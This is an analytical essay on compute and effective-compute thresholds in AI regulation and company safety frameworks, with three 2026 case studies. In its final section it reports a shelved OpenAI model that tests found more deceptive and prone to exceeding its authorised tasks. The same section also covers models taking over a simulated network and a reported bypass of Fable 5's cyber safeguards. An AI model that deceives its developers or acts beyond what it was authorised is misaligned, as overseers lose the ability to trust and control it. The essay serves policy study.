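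Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), companies that modify someone else's model also take on a developer's duties when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the usual sign of such a change is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24 operations.

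A company often can't find out how much computation the original developer used. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the guidelines then set fixed thresholds of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model is classed as a systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it is not.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used for later fine-tuning. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's AI Act, but none of the three laws adopted effective compute as its measure.

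A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone* estimated from limited data, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 could be matched two years later with about 2.8 × 10^23, far below the EU's threshold.

Larger training budgets also push more models over the threshold, including some that are no longer among the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold in the coming months. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not then committed to doing so. France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon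 be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A higher threshold would spare ordinary models but would also exempt more models that are dangerous despite being trained with little computation.

### The case for a crude trigger

A developer can know how many operations a training run will use before it ends, and usually before it starts. A cluster of 25,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116. Regulators could ask for a safety plan during that time, but nobody can know a model's benchmark scores before it exists. Effective compute depends on scores, so it is available later than the operation count, though developers can estimate it during training. Anthropic's first policy required testing during training.

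A count of operations is also hard to dispute, because developers can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the training time, and an auditor can check it. Effective compute is much easier to dispute, since the result in the worked example fell above or below 4 depending on the weights and the type of average. The newer wording is even easier to dispute, because outsiders have no calculation to check when a company decides whether a model is "significantly more capable".

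The strongest argument for these triggers is that they were mostly meant to start testing, not to measure danger. If a harmless model crosses a fourfold threshold, the company loses about a month of staff time to testing. If a model reaches only 3.9, the company can still catch a problem in the next round of tests, provided the tests leave enough margin. The difference between 3.9 and 4.05 therefore hardly matters for deciding when to test.

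A trigger based on effective compute is also reached sooner when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace. A fourfold rise would take about 7.6 months at the normal pace and 3.8 months at the faster one. Reports due every three to six months do not become more frequent when progress speeds up, so Anthropic now relies on its staff to recognise when a model needs a separate analysis.

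### What one number can miss

Techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can improve a model a lot after its main training run, at little cost. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed improved models more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single technique could therefore have exceeded Anthropic's fourfold trigger. Anthropic had no good way to measure such gains, so it tried to cover them by also testing after a set number of months.

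The EU's rule for modified models has the same weakness. If the original model took 10^25 operations, fine-tuning with 1% of that would use 10^23, about 1/33 of the one-third threshold. The guidelines describe the threshold as indicative, so the Commission could still find that a small modification had made a significant change, but only if someone noticed the change first.

An aggregate can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Suppose a developer measures a new model's gains on ten tests in doublings of training and averages them. The gain is equivalent to 1.5 times the training on nine tests and 100 times on the tenth, which measures hacking. The average corresponds to a multiple of only 2.3, well below a fourfold trigger, whereas the arithmetic mean of the ten multiples would be 11, which would set it off. Anthropic's rule reduced this risk by using only tests in risky domains, but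 averaging could still hide a jump in one of those domains.

### Three decisions in 2026

If summary numbers distort important decisions, the effect should show up in the reasons companies and governments give for stopping or restricting a model.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The stated evidence therefore came from specific tests of behaviour, but Jain's explanation did not include scores, so it doesn't show how far short the model fell. A general capability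 index would not have helped identify these problems, because a model can be both more capable and more deceptive.

OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". Its 2025 safety framework described that level in words. One way to reach it was to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models took over a simulated company network without help in every attempt they completed, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. However, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards and included no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that they could break into a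 well-defended company.

An aggregate score can miss this kind of jump. On the Artificial Analysis index in September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Readers could not tell from those scores that one model always succeeded at an attack on which the other always failed.

The US government restricted Anthropic's models more abruptly. On June 12, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

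The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the order cited national security authorities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, by the company's account, the government issued it because of a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It also said that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted by LBC, 2026).

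By Anthropic's account, the government acted on a specific weakness, not an aggregate. A multiplier may still have influenced how serious that weakness seemed. Fable 5 normally passed cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the danger of a bypass depended on how much better Fable 5 was at hacking. Anthropic's test results support multipliers from 1.3 to 66. Unless the government publishes its reasoning, outsiders cannot tell which figures, if any, officials had seen.

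None of the public explanations for these three decisions relies on an aggregate or a multiplier, which counts against the idea that summary numbers drive the most visible decisions. Summary numbers may matter more earlier, when a company decides which models to examine closely. Google's current framework uses general benchmarks for part of that decision, though staff can also run lighter versions of its danger tests. If a model improved only slightly overall but became much better at hacking, a company that relied on general scores might skip the full assessment. Outsiders would probably never learn of the mistake, because companies have no reason to announce tests they didn't run.
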